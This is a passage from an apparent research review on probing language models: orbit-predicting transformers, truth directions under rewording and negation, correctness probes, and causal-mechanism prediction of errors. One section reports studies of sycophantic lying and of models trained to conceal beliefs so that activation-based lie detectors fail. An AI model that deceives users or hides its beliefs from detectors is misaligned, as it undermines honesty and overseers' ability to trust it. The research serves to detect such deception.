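None of these studies changed a network's internal representation of force to see whether the planet's predicted path changed. For Othello-GPT, researchers edited a disc in the network's representation of the board and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the new board. The equivalent test here would shift the activations until a probe's estimate of the force doubled, then check whether the predicted next position moved towards the star by the extra distance calculated from Newton's law. For an Earth-like planet and one-week steps, that distance would be only about one bin, so the test would need longer steps or continuous coordinates.

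Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They trained transformers of almost the same size as the original on 100,000 single-planet orbits, and gave some of them the second task of predicting the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. These networks did not use the second output when forecasting, but their average squared forecasting error still fell from 0.86 to 0.14 AU² across five training runs.

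The second task therefore changed something that matters for prediction, but not necessarily by making the network use angular momentum, because the task's labels also carry information about velocity and mass. When Christou and colleagues supplied those quantities to both kinds of network, the errors were 0.23 and 0.14 AU², and the second task helped in only three of the five runs. More accurate position forecasts also did not always conserve angular momentum better, since the design with the lowest position error in their main comparison let angular momentum drift more than a simpler design did.

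### Whether it carries over to new orbits and tasks

Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based network would cope better with radically unfamiliar situations, but they did not test either kind of network out of distribution. Which kind copes better probably depends on the shift. If another large body bends a planet's path away from an ellipse, a network that fits ellipses should fail. If the star becomes heavier, a network given only two positions cannot detect the change, but a longer record reveals it.

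Christou and colleagues tested changed orbits, though they did not compare Keplerian with Newtonian networks. They fine-tuned each network on 25 force labels per orbit, then applied it without further training to more elongated orbits and to systems whose star had twice the mass. The scores are the average cosine of the angle between the predicted and true force, so 1 is perfect and 0 means a right angle.

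| Network | Original orbits | Eccentricity 0.45 | Star's mass doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute coordinates | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.271 |
| Relative coordinates and temporal training | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.413 |

The second network receives positions relative to the star, and its temporal training has it predict how its representation of a planet changes as the planet moves. It did better in every column, but a cosine of 0.544 still corresponds to an angle of 57 degrees. The force always points at the star, whose position is known, so the missing masses cannot explain these errors in direction. The results come from a single pretraining run. An eccentricity of 0.45 lies within the range of the pretraining data, so only the heavier star might count as a new kind of system.

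These scores support the original finding that ordinary fine-tuning does not turn an orbit predictor into a good predictor of force. Christou and colleagues did not compare fine-tuning with a probe of the frozen network, so the scores do not show whether the pretrained network lacked the information or fine-tuning damaged it. If Internò and colleagues are right, a user who needs forces should fit a linear readout to the frozen network. Internò and colleagues leave for future work how to teach a network new tasks while protecting what it already represents.

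Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) without changing their weights. They gave the models a planet's position at 450 times and the size of the force at ten of them, without explaining that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other times were poor. Fine-tuning cannot have caused these errors, but the models had to recognise the quantity from ten numbers, so they could have failed either because they did not know the law or because they did not identify the task.

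## Truth representations in language models under rewording

None of the planetary studies tested whether a network used the force that a probe could read from it. Researchers have run this kind of test on language models for a more general property, whether a statement is true. They have also studied whether a probe can still read that property when the statement is reworded, misspelled or translated.

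A truth probe separates true statements from false ones using a model's activations, usually those at the last token. Training a model only to predict text could lead it to represent truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, point out that if true statements tend to appear near other true statements, a model predicts the next words better when it represents whether the text so far has been accurate. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data with this property. It first memorised individual facts and much later began to separate true from false along a line, which lowered its prediction error.

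### A shared direction for truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argue that large models represent the truth of simple statements along one direction, whatever the subject. They used short, uncontroversial statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. Their *mass-mean probe* takes the average activation μ for the true statements and for the false ones, and uses the difference as its direction:

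θ = μ_true − μ_false

The probe classifies a statement as true if θ · h is positive, where h is the statement's activation minus the overall average. On the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, probes trained only on number comparisons classified statements about Spanish words with over 95% accuracy.

Such a probe might be detecting probable text instead of true text. For plain statements about cities, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log-probability that the 70B model gave the statement. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". Marks and Tegmark therefore trained another probe to separate likely from unlikely endings in text that states no facts. It did worse than chance on datasets where true statements are improbable, so text probability cannot explain the truth probes' results.

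They also tested whether the model uses these directions when it judges truth. They gave it statements about Spanish words to label as true or false and added the direction, θ, to the activations at the end of each false one. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones. In the 13B model, a mass-mean direction learned from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85, and subtracting it from the activations for true statements scored 0.97. The direction from a logistic regression probe that classified about as well scored only 0.33 and 0.52, another sign that accuracy is not enough to identify the direction the model uses.

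The intervention worked on a topic absent from the probe's training data, which makes it stronger evidence than most probe results. But truth and log-probability correlated at 0.95 among the statements about Spanish words, and the direction for likely text scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the same experiment. A test on negated statements, where truth and probability conflict, would have better shown which of the two explains the result.

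### Why negation reverses a probe

An early objection came from Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that truth probes built by Azaria and Mitchell failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark suggest that such probes may read how closely two things are associated. Suppose a representation contains truth t and association a, each either +1 or −1, and a probe computes

0.3t + 0.7a

A plain statement such as "Paris is in France" is true exactly when its terms go together, so a always equals t and the probe is always right. Negating the statement reverses its truth but keeps the same terms, so a equals −t. The probe then computes −0.4t and is wrong every time. Training on plain and negated statements together prevents this, because only t predicts the label in both.

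Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found this reversal in Llama 3.1 8B. From layer 4 onward, probes trained on statements about cities without negation separated true from false almost perfectly on similar statements. In layers 4 to 10, these probes had an AUC close to 0 on negated statements, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both kinds of statement. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the variance related to truth, compared with about 10% for one that does not reverse. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and after that the direction that does not reverse explained more. Whether a truth probe works on negated statements therefore depends partly on the layer it is trained on.

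### Testing the probe and testing the representation

Levinstein and Herrmann's objection rests on a *transfer test*, in which researchers train a probe on familiar text and apply it unchanged to unfamiliar text. In a *refitting test*, researchers train a new probe on the unfamiliar text and test it on further examples of the same kind. As with the map probes, a failed transfer test may mean only that the information has moved, but a failed refitting test suggests that that kind of probe can no longer recover it.

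Poulis and colleagues tested probes on statements about how many cities in a list belong to a given country. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five, but a new probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82, so most of the loss came from the first probe's failure to transfer. On calculations with three arithmetic operations, where the prompt asked whether the result was correct, even a new probe reached only 0.59. They did not check whether the model itself could judge these calculations, and if it could not, it may not have represented their truth at all.

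Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, had drawn a similar distinction for models that judge which of two responses follows an instruction better. They divided a model's accuracy after training on one kind of data by its accuracy after training on the target data. A model that scores 60% after the first training and 80% after the second therefore shows 75% of its capability. They also warned that training on the target data can teach a model new skills or let it exploit accidental cues, and removed such cues from some of their datasets.

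The same warning applies to refitted probes. If every statement in a dataset is negated, a new probe can use the association between Paris and France with the sign reversed, and it will look like a perfect truth probe even if the representation does not contain truth. Passing a refitting test therefore shows that something in the representation tracks the label on the new text, but that may not be what the original probe used.

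### Ten models and altered statements

The largest refitting test of truth is Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They studied ten models from the Llama, OLMo, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. One dataset, True-False, contains simple statements. The others (MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA) are question sets, and each item joins a question to one candidate answer. They altered the text in five ways:

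- typing errors, with one to five characters changed
- stray punctuation, at intervals from every 25 characters down to every 5
- negation, added automatically and with the truth label reversed
- clauses reordered to sound like Yoda, the *Star Wars* character
- machine translation into French and Spanish

They trained and tested new linear and nonlinear probes for each altered version. They also asked the model directly whether each statement was correct and recorded the probability it gave to "correct", a method called P(True).

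To measure how unfamiliar a text is, they used *perplexity*. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 have a perplexity of 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. For each dataset, Haller and colleagues fitted a line to AUC against average perplexity across all its versions. A negative slope means true and false statements become harder to separate as perplexity rises.

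On the original True-False statements, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. These are the slopes on that dataset for seven of the models:

| Model | Nonlinear probe | Linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.98 | −0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.49 | −0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.69 | −0.70 |
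| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 | −0.84 | −0.54 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.08 |

With the nonlinear probe on Llama 3.1 8B, the slope was steepest on MMLU, at −1.76.

The decline is clear for Llama and OLMo but not for Gemma, where several slopes on the other datasets were zero or positive. All four of the linear probe's slopes for Gemma 3 4B were 0.00 with an error of 0.00, so the probe must have scored almost the same on every version. A probe that had learned nothing would do the same, so a flat slope is not always a sign of robustness. Haller and colleagues recognise this problem for their smallest Llama model, which they left out of the comparison of sizes because its AUC started at only 0.59.

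Haller and colleagues also repeated the MMLU analysis using only questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly. The AUC was higher for these questions, but the slopes were steeper. The slope was −0.67 for the nonlinear probe, compared with −0.53 for all questions, and −0.67 for P(True), compared with −0.59. They conclude that a good benchmark score does not imply a robust representation. That is fair, but the model had answered the original questions, not the altered ones, so the result does not show whether it still answered correctly when the probe could no longer find the right answer.

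### What the slopes measure

Perplexity is a poor scale for comparing these changes across texts of different lengths. If a typing error lowers the probability of the second token in the example above from 0.25 to 0.001, the perplexity rises from 4 to about 25. In a 30-token text with the same starting perplexity, the same error raises it only to about 4.8. Slopes for short statements and long questions are therefore hard to compare. Some of the steepest declines were in history topics, whose items are about ten times as long as those in most other subjects.

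Comparisons between models have a similar problem, because perplexity is computed separately with each model. If altered text raises perplexity half as much in one model as in another, the same loss of AUC gives the first model a slope twice as steep. This may partly explain why the 70B model looks so fragile. Haller and colleagues call their slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope on a single predictor cannot be below −1, and one of theirs is −5.30. The slopes therefore show the direction of the change better than its size.

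To check the scale, Haller and colleagues counted how often the six-token sequences in each version occur in OLMo's training data. Across 12 versions of True-False, these counts had a correlation of −0.69 with perplexity, so the two measures share about half their variance. AUC also fell as the counts fell, which supports the main finding. Translation was the exception, since it hardly changed perplexity but lowered AUC more than that change would predict. Perplexity therefore does not capture everything that affects the probe.

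Translation could also make a true statement false while its label stays the same, for example by getting a name or a technical term wrong. If translation reversed the truth of 10% of the true statements and 10% of the false ones, a probe that ranked every statement by its actual truth would have an AUC of only 0.90. Typing errors can do the same, for example by turning "Iran" into "Iraq", and heavy punctuation can make a name unrecognisable. Part of the decline may therefore come from errors in the text rather than from the model. Haller and colleagues accept that some of the changes are unnatural and say that they wanted to make text unfamiliar rather than to test realistic use.

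Automatic negation seems to have done little damage. On True-False, it left both perplexity and the AUC of newly trained probes unchanged for Llama 3.1 8B. Haller and colleagues infer that Levinstein and Herrmann had found a fault in the trained probe rather than in the representation. Poulis and colleagues' findings about the middle layers fit this. But a probe trained on negated statements can succeed by reversing an association, so the unchanged AUC is weak evidence that the model represents truth after negation. P(True) cannot succeed this way because it is not retrained, and it did fall on negated statements.

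Haller and colleagues also did not fully refit the probes. They chose the best layer for each dataset on the original text, used it for every altered version, and always read the last token. Truth might have been readable from another layer or token. But P(True) does not depend on that choice, and it also declined, more steeply than the probes did for the 8B model. So the models do seem to judge altered statements less well. Their knowledge may be tied to familiar wording, as Haller and colleagues argue, or they may only have failed to understand the garbled sentences.

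### Probes for a model's own mistakes

A 2026 study appears to reach the opposite conclusion. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, studied probes that predict whether a model's own answer is correct, so that a system can withhold doubtful ones. They trained over 2,000 such probes, always on 1,800 examples, and tested them on question answering and summarisation. Their measure rejects the answers the probe considers least reliable and records how much the quality of the rest improves. Perfect ordering scores 1 and random ordering scores 0. These are the results for a probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B:

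| Training data for the probe | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training set | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

For short answers, the probability the model assigns to its own answer scored 0.57 without any training. In the transfer tests, only one of the eleven methods compared beat this baseline, and only when trained on nine other datasets. Middle layers transferred better than the last layer, and averaging over all the answer's tokens worked better than reading only the final one. Neither choice made much difference on familiar data, where a developer would normally tune a probe.

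Stacey and colleagues argue that the information is still there, because linear probes work well when trained and tested on each dataset separately. For three sets of questions, the rank correlation between the probe's prediction and the quality of new answers was 0.52, 0.54 and 0.35 when the probe was trained on the same dataset, and 0.25, 0.27 and −0.09 when it was trained on summaries. They conclude that the representation relates to correctness differently across datasets. The same-dataset correlations are moderate, so the claim that these probes work well needs some qualification, particularly for long answers. Part of the failure on long answers comes from the automatic score for correctness. When GPT-5 graded the answers instead, the probe trained on nine other datasets scored 0.14 on long answers, up from 0.03.

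Refitting restored the probes' performance in one study but not in the other, partly because the probes had different targets. Haller and colleagues label a statement by whether it is true in the world, while Stacey and colleagues label a model's own answer by whether it is correct. A correctness probe can do well by detecting hard questions, without representing which answer is true. If a model wrongly represents Sydney as the capital of Australia, a probe for what the model represents as true will label that answer true, but a correctness probe might still label it wrong because the model tends to fail on questions about capitals.

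More importantly, the studies differ in whether the text was unfamiliar to the probe or to the language model. Stacey and colleagues moved probes between datasets of ordinary, well-formed text, which was new to the probe but similar to much of the text the language model was trained on. Haller and colleagues altered the text until it was unfamiliar to the language model. The results agree where the studies overlap, since Haller and colleagues' new probes had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.98 on the unaltered versions of all four datasets. The findings are therefore compatible, because a new probe can recover the signal on a new kind of clean text but recovers less of it when the text is distorted.

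The two studies differ in both target and type of shift, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters more. Fitting new correctness probes on misspelt questions would help separate the two, but it would require regrading the model's answers, since misspellings may cause new mistakes. Another approach is to predict mistakes from internal variables already shown to affect the answer.

### Grammar and learners' essays

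Probes for some properties generalise better than probes for correctness. In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, Li and Kim (2026) fitted mass-mean probes to the last layer of 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained each probe on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". The probes generalised to many other kinds of grammatical error and, to some degree, to other languages. Plausibility, factual truth and other properties that correlate with grammaticality could not fully explain the probes' success.

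This is stronger evidence for a general representation than a high score on one kind of error. But Li and Kim count a probe as successful if its accuracy is significantly higher, and at least five points higher, than that of a probe trained on shuffled labels. A probe with 56% accuracy could pass, so broad success by this standard does not mean that the probe could reliably find mistakes.

Probes for language proficiency carry over much less well. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes on seven models to grade essays by language learners on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2. The essays came from nine collections in seven languages. They measured agreement with the official grades by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Average kappa was 0.587 when training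 and test essays came from the same mixture, but 0.379 on a collection left out of training. The probes' lead over a simple model that used only essay length, sentence length and word length shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

Part of the first score can come from recognising which collection an essay belongs to. In the Italian collection, 775 of the 806 essays are at levels A2 or B1, while almost all of the 488 in one English collection are at B1 or above. Based on the published counts, a rule that gave every essay its collection's average level, rounded to a whole level, would have a kappa of about 0.23 on the mixture and 0 within any one collection. Map probes that recognise the country have the same advantage on a random split.

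The models may still represent proficiency despite the failure on new collections. The grades may mean different things, since some come from trained raters, some from exams and some from the course a student was taking. Grammaticality labels, by contrast, follow much the same kind of rule in every dataset. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan also ran only a transfer test in the second case. Training a new probe within each collection would show whether the information remains readable there.

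### Truth and lying in larger models

The clearest recent defence of a general truth direction is *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), which tested Llama 3.3 70B on truths of definition, fact, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of the five worked well on the others. But these probes failed, with an AUC of about 0.55, on *sycophantic lying*, in which the model changes its answer to match one the user suggested. They failed about as badly when the model was told to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement broke the instruction.

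A single probe trained on all the kinds of truth together did well on every kind. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that the narrower probes failed to find it. A shared direction could exist despite poor transfer between two kinds of truth, but a joint probe could also succeed without one. If factual truth varied along one direction and sycophancy along another at right angles to it, the sum of the two would classify both correctly, although the model represented nothing common to them. A better test would be to leave one kind out of the joint training and then test the probe on it.

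The causal evidence also favours the narrower directions. Ying and colleagues found that moving the activations along a direction specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers relative to wrong ones, while moving them along the general direction made performance slightly worse. They accept that the model may encode general truth without using it to choose its output.

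Further training can change how well a probe generalises. Probes trained on basic truths detected sycophancy in the 70B model with an AUC of 0.74 before it was trained as a chat assistant and 0.62 afterwards. In the 8B model, the AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.59. A developer who tests a probe on one version of a model therefore cannot assume that it will work on the next.

It is also unclear whether every sycophantic answer is a lie. In these tests the user claims expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and Ying and colleagues treat the model's earlier answer as what it believes. If the model instead changed its belief because it took the user's opinion as evidence, a truth probe should not mark the new answer as false.

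Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to conceal beliefs that can be checked in their written reasoning and that carry over to new tasks. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters that were simply told to lie, four kinds of lie detector improved with model capability. On the 13 trained models, the three detectors that use activations or output probabilities became much less accurate. The fourth, a judge that reads the written reasoning, remained strong, with a balanced accuracy of 82%, but Cooney notes that choosing models whose beliefs appear in that reasoning gave the judge an advantage.

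## Predicting language model errors from causal mechanisms

Stacey and colleagues tested correctness probes on new datasets and found that most of the probes predicted a language model's mistakes less well than the model's own confidence did. Those probes could use any activation pattern that correlated with right answers. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, instead start from variables that a model has been shown to use when answering familiar questions. They then check whether the model still computes those variables on an unfamiliar question, and predict a right answer if it does. This directly tests whether evidence of causal use on familiar data supports a prediction about unfamiliar data.

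### Swapping a comparison between two runs

Their clearest example is PriceTag, a task from *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023). The prompt gives a price range and the price of an item, and the model must say whether the item falls within the range. A simple algorithm needs two comparisons:

L = the item costs more than the lower bound

U = the item costs less than the upper bound

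answer = "yes" if L and U are both true, otherwise "no"

For an item at 7 and a range from 5 to 10, L and U are both true and the answer is "yes". A model could also reach this answer by, for example, checking that the item's distance from the middle of the range is less than half the range's width (0.5 < 2.5). The two algorithms agree on every question, so the model's answers alone cannot show which one it uses.

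An *interchange intervention* can. Researchers run the model on a base question and on a source question, copy part of the source's representation into the base's run, and let the later layers finish. They then compare the new answer with the algorithm's answer after the same swap. Take the item at 7 as the base, with two source questions that use the same range:

| Source item | Comparison copied | L and U after the swap | Algorithm's answer |
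|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | L | false, true | No |
| 3 | U | true, true | Yes |
| 12 | L | true, true | Yes |
| 12 | U | true, false | No |

Both source questions have the answer "no", so copying a part that holds the final answer would give "no" in all four swaps. Only a part that holds a single comparison gives the pattern in the last column. The edits to Othello-GPT's board used the same principle, except that the new value came from a probe instead of another real input.

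### Distributed alignment search

A comparison may be spread over thousands of neurons, so researchers need a way to find the part to copy. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for a direction, or a few directions, in the activations at a chosen layer and token. If A is the projection onto those directions, the swap is

r_new = r_base − A r_base + A r_source

For example, let the activations have two coordinates and the direction be (0.6, 0.8). The base activation (2, 1) has a component of 2.0 along this direction, and the source activation (−1, 0) has a component of −0.6. The swap gives (0.44, −1.08), which has the source's component along the direction and the base's component at right angles to it.

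DAS begins with arbitrary directions and adjusts them by gradient descent until the model's answers after each swap match the algorithm's. The model's weights stay fixed. Huang and colleagues trained the directions on 10,000 pairs of questions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had answered correctly. They found both comparisons at the whole-number part of the item's price, L in layers 8 to 10 and U in layers 11 and 12. The measure of success is *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps after which the model gives the algorithm's answer.

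Wu and colleagues had used IIA to choose between algorithms for Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters that got 85% of these questions right. The best IIA was 0.90 for L alone and 0.86 for L and U together, but only 0.70 for the midpoint of the range and 0.72 for a variable that stores the range. Directions found with one price range also worked on another, with an IIA of 0.95.

DAS searches so flexibly that it can find structure that isn't there. It reached an IIA of up to 0.69 on a network with random weights, which could not do the task at all. A classifier that always gave the most common answer would score about the same. The IIA fell to zero on every robustness check. A high IIA is therefore much better evidence when it holds on prompts that were not used in the search.

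### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

Huang and colleagues turn these located variables into two predictors. *Counterfactual simulation* asks whether the variable from a new question has its expected effect in other contexts:

1. Run the model on the new question and record the variable's representation, V.
2. Take k familiar questions that the model answered correctly.
3. Insert V into each of those runs, leaving everything else, the background B, as it was.
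4. Count how often the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

The average over the k runs estimates how strongly the answer depends on the variable alone:

P(answer | V) ≈ (1/k) Σ P(answer | V, B_i)

Suppose the new question is again about the item at 7, and the model correctly rejected an item at 3 in one of the familiar questions. Inserting a true L should change that "no" to "yes". If the expected answer appears in nine runs out of ten, the score is 0.9. A weak or garbled L would leave more of the old answers unchanged. For tasks whose answers are hard to parse, another version of the score uses the average log-probability of the expected answer's first n tokens.

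*Value probing* is cheaper. It trains a linear classifier τ to read the variable's value from the located directions, using familiar questions, and scores a new question by the classifier's highest probability:

score = max_j τ_j(V)

If the classifier gives "L is true" a probability of 0.97, the score is 0.97. With a score of 0.55, the model may have confused the two values. Huang and colleagues expect low scores both near the boundary between values and far outside the region the classifier was trained on. The second expectation is doubtful for a linear classifier, which usually becomes more confident as a point moves away from the boundary. That may be one reason value probing did worse in their tests.

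They compared these predictions with two older approaches. One uses the model's confidence, measured as the average log-probability of either the first output tokens or the tokens that state the answer. The other is a correctness probe, which they fitted at the last prompt token, on background variables, and at the location DAS had found.

### Five tasks and their shifts

The shifts change details that should not matter to the algorithm, and Huang and colleagues picked ones that lowered the model's accuracy.

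| Task | What the model must do | Shifts | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag | Say whether a price is within a range | Another currency symbol; odd spelling and punctuation | 96% to 91%; 96% to 80% |
| IOI | Give the name that a sentence mentions only once | Names of Chinese poets, in Chinese; reworded question | 98% to 83%; 98% to 71% |
| RAVEL | Give the country a city is in | Template in Japanese; examples only from Suriname | 90% to 86%; 90% to 72% |
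| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Options named Alfa, Bravo and so on; an extra option stating that the answer is A | 65% to 60%; 65% to 55% |
| UnlearnHP | Obey an instruction to feign ignorance of Harry Potter | Longer passages; reworded question | 97% to 96%; 97% to 92% |

On a poster about the work, Huang and colleagues give an example from MMLU. The model answered an algebra question correctly when the options were labelled with letters, but chose the wrong option when they were labelled with code words.

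The algorithms for the last three tasks are much less complete than the one for PriceTag. For MMLU, the only variable is the position of the correct option in the list, which covers how the model reports an answer but not how it works out the algebra. For UnlearnHP, the only variable is one that governs refusal.

The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives the AUC for predicting whether an answer was right, on familiar prompts and on seven of the ten shifts. The confidence column shows the best of four versions in each row, which gives confidence an advantage.

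| Test data | Confidence | Probe, background | Probe, last token | Probe, causal location | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, familiar | 0.804 | 0.595 | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.888 | 0.907 |
| PriceTag, new currency | 0.631 | 0.556 | 0.627 | 0.693 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| IOI, familiar | 0.935 | 0.737 | 0.822 | 0.914 | 0.804 | 0.999 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.541 | 0.607 | 0.806 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
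| RAVEL, familiar | 0.836 | 0.859 | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.603 | 0.908 |
| RAVEL, Japanese template | 0.908 | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.910 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL, Suriname examples | 0.739 | 0.837 | 0.858 | 0.917 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| MMLU, familiar | 0.810 | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.804 | 0.798 | 0.785 |
| MMLU, extra option | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, familiar | 0.682 | 0.721 | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.774 | 0.919 |
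| UnlearnHP, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.656 | 0.830 | 0.828 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded | 0.739 | 0.660 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on eight of the ten shifts, and Huang and colleagues report an average gain in AUC of 13.84% over earlier methods. The best single alternative, confidence in the first tokens, averages 0.72 across the ten shifts. Picking the best alternative for each shift would raise that average to 0.80 and shrink the advantage of counterfactual simulation. Its advantage is largest on IOI and PriceTag, where the algorithm is fully known. It is only four points on MMLU with the extra option, and confidence did better on longer Harry Potter passages.

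Comparing the probes is the fairest test of whether a causal location matters, because they use the same method at different locations. On familiar PriceTag and RAVEL prompts, the probe at the last token does exactly as well as the one at the causal location. Under all six shifts of PriceTag, IOI and RAVEL, the probe at the causal location does better, by 2 to 22 points. A developer who saw only the familiar results would have had no reason to prefer the causal location on PriceTag or RAVEL. MMLU and UnlearnHP cannot be used for this comparison, because their causal variable is at the last token of the prompt, so both probes read the same location.

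Huang and colleagues also varied the size of the shift by giving the model two example cities from one country before asking about a city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, accuracy was 89%, and the best version of confidence predicted errors as well as simulation did (scores of 0.933 and 0.932). With examples from Suriname, accuracy was 72%, and the score for confidence fell to 0.739 while the score for simulation stayed at 0.931. This is strong evidence for simulation on this task, since confidence became less useful as errors became more common.

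Huang and colleagues' conclusion that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour is too strong. On the reworded IOI prompts, a probe on background variables scored 0.749, compared with 0.665 for the probe at the causal location. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) also found, in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, that attention patterns observed without intervention can predict how small transformers will behave out of distribution on a balanced-brackets task.

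### Errors the check can miss

The errors that counterfactual simulation can detect depend on where its expected answer comes from. In the simplest version, the expected answer is the model's own answer to the new question. Suppose the model places Lille in Belgium, and its country variable clearly holds "Belgium". Inserting that variable into other runs will produce "Belgium" every time, so the check will pass a wrong answer. The method is better suited to detecting errors in which the variable is weak or the answer did not come from it. Its high AUC suggests that most errors on IOI and RAVEL were of these kinds, but clearly represented wrong answers may be more common in other domains.

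For tasks with several variables, Huang and colleagues infer the expected value either from the model's answer or from the question. Using the model's answer has the same weakness. Using the question requires the researcher to work out the correct comparison, and anyone who can do that for both bounds already knows whether the item is in range. PriceTag is therefore useful for testing the idea, but nobody needs the prediction for that task.

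The model may also represent a variable correctly and still answer wrongly. Wu and colleagues tested L and U on 1,000 questions that Alpaca had got wrong and found an IIA of 0.71. They think the model was following the same algorithm but narrowly missing the right output. Huang and colleagues found variables in earlier layers that had a high IIA but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not its final answer is right. When variables have a similar IIA, they suggest choosing the one that predicts correctness better.

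The opposite mistake can happen when the model reaches the right answer by another route. In PriceTag, Huang and colleagues noticed that if the item is below the lower bound, the model may correctly answer "no" without checking the upper bound, so a test for U could find nothing. They could allow for this route because they knew about it. A shift might also move a variable to another layer or token, where directions found on familiar prompts would miss it. The results suggest that this rarely happened here, but the shifts were mild. For example, one changed the currency symbol in the prompt template to another that is hardly new to Llama. Huang and colleagues define a shift relative to the algorithm, not the training data, partly because they cannot inspect the training data.

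Most importantly, someone has to propose the algorithm before the search can begin, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". Huang and colleagues reply that finding algorithms is a separate problem, and that tools that automatically describe features in words might supply simple ones. They also argue that partial knowledge is enough, such as knowing the shared format of multiple-choice questions. The MMLU results only modestly support this second argument, because simulation performed slightly worse than confidence on familiar questions.

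Predicting an error does not correct it, and a predictor can also flag right answers. With an AUC of 0.856, as on PriceTag with a new currency, a threshold might catch 75% of errors and flag 20% of right answers. The model is wrong 9% of the time on those prompts, so among 1,000 answers the threshold would flag about 68 errors and 182 right answers. Simulation also multiplies the compute needed to generate an answer by k. However, neither DAS nor simulation needs examples of wrong answers, which can be scarce for a reliable model.

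### Larger models and other networks

The largest model on which Huang and colleagues tried counterfactual simulation has 13 billion parameters, and they tested that model only on familiar RAVEL prompts. Simulation scored 0.877 when they parsed the answers and 0.608 when they used first-token probabilities, while the best version of confidence scored 0.649. They skipped simulation on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the computation required, though confidence reached 0.898 on that model.

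The closest follow-up, *Inside-Out*, studies vision transformers rather than language models. It extracts a network's circuit, the causal interactions between its internal representations, and derives two label-free measures from it. One helps to choose a network for new data before deployment, and the other monitors performance under distribution shift afterwards. Both assess a network's performance on a dataset, whereas counterfactual simulation assesses individual answers. The causal approach remains a proposal for open-ended writing by large language models. Huang and colleagues suggest starting with texts that have a checkable structure, such as medical records in which each statement refers to an entry in a table.

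### Predicting success before the model answers

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, fit linear probes to activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, to predict whether it will solve a mathematics or programming problem. This does not require knowing what algorithm the model uses. The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, on three sets of mathematics problems. An attempt counts as a success if the most common of five answers is right.

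| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | AUC, linear probe | AUC, nonlinear probe | AUC, words in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

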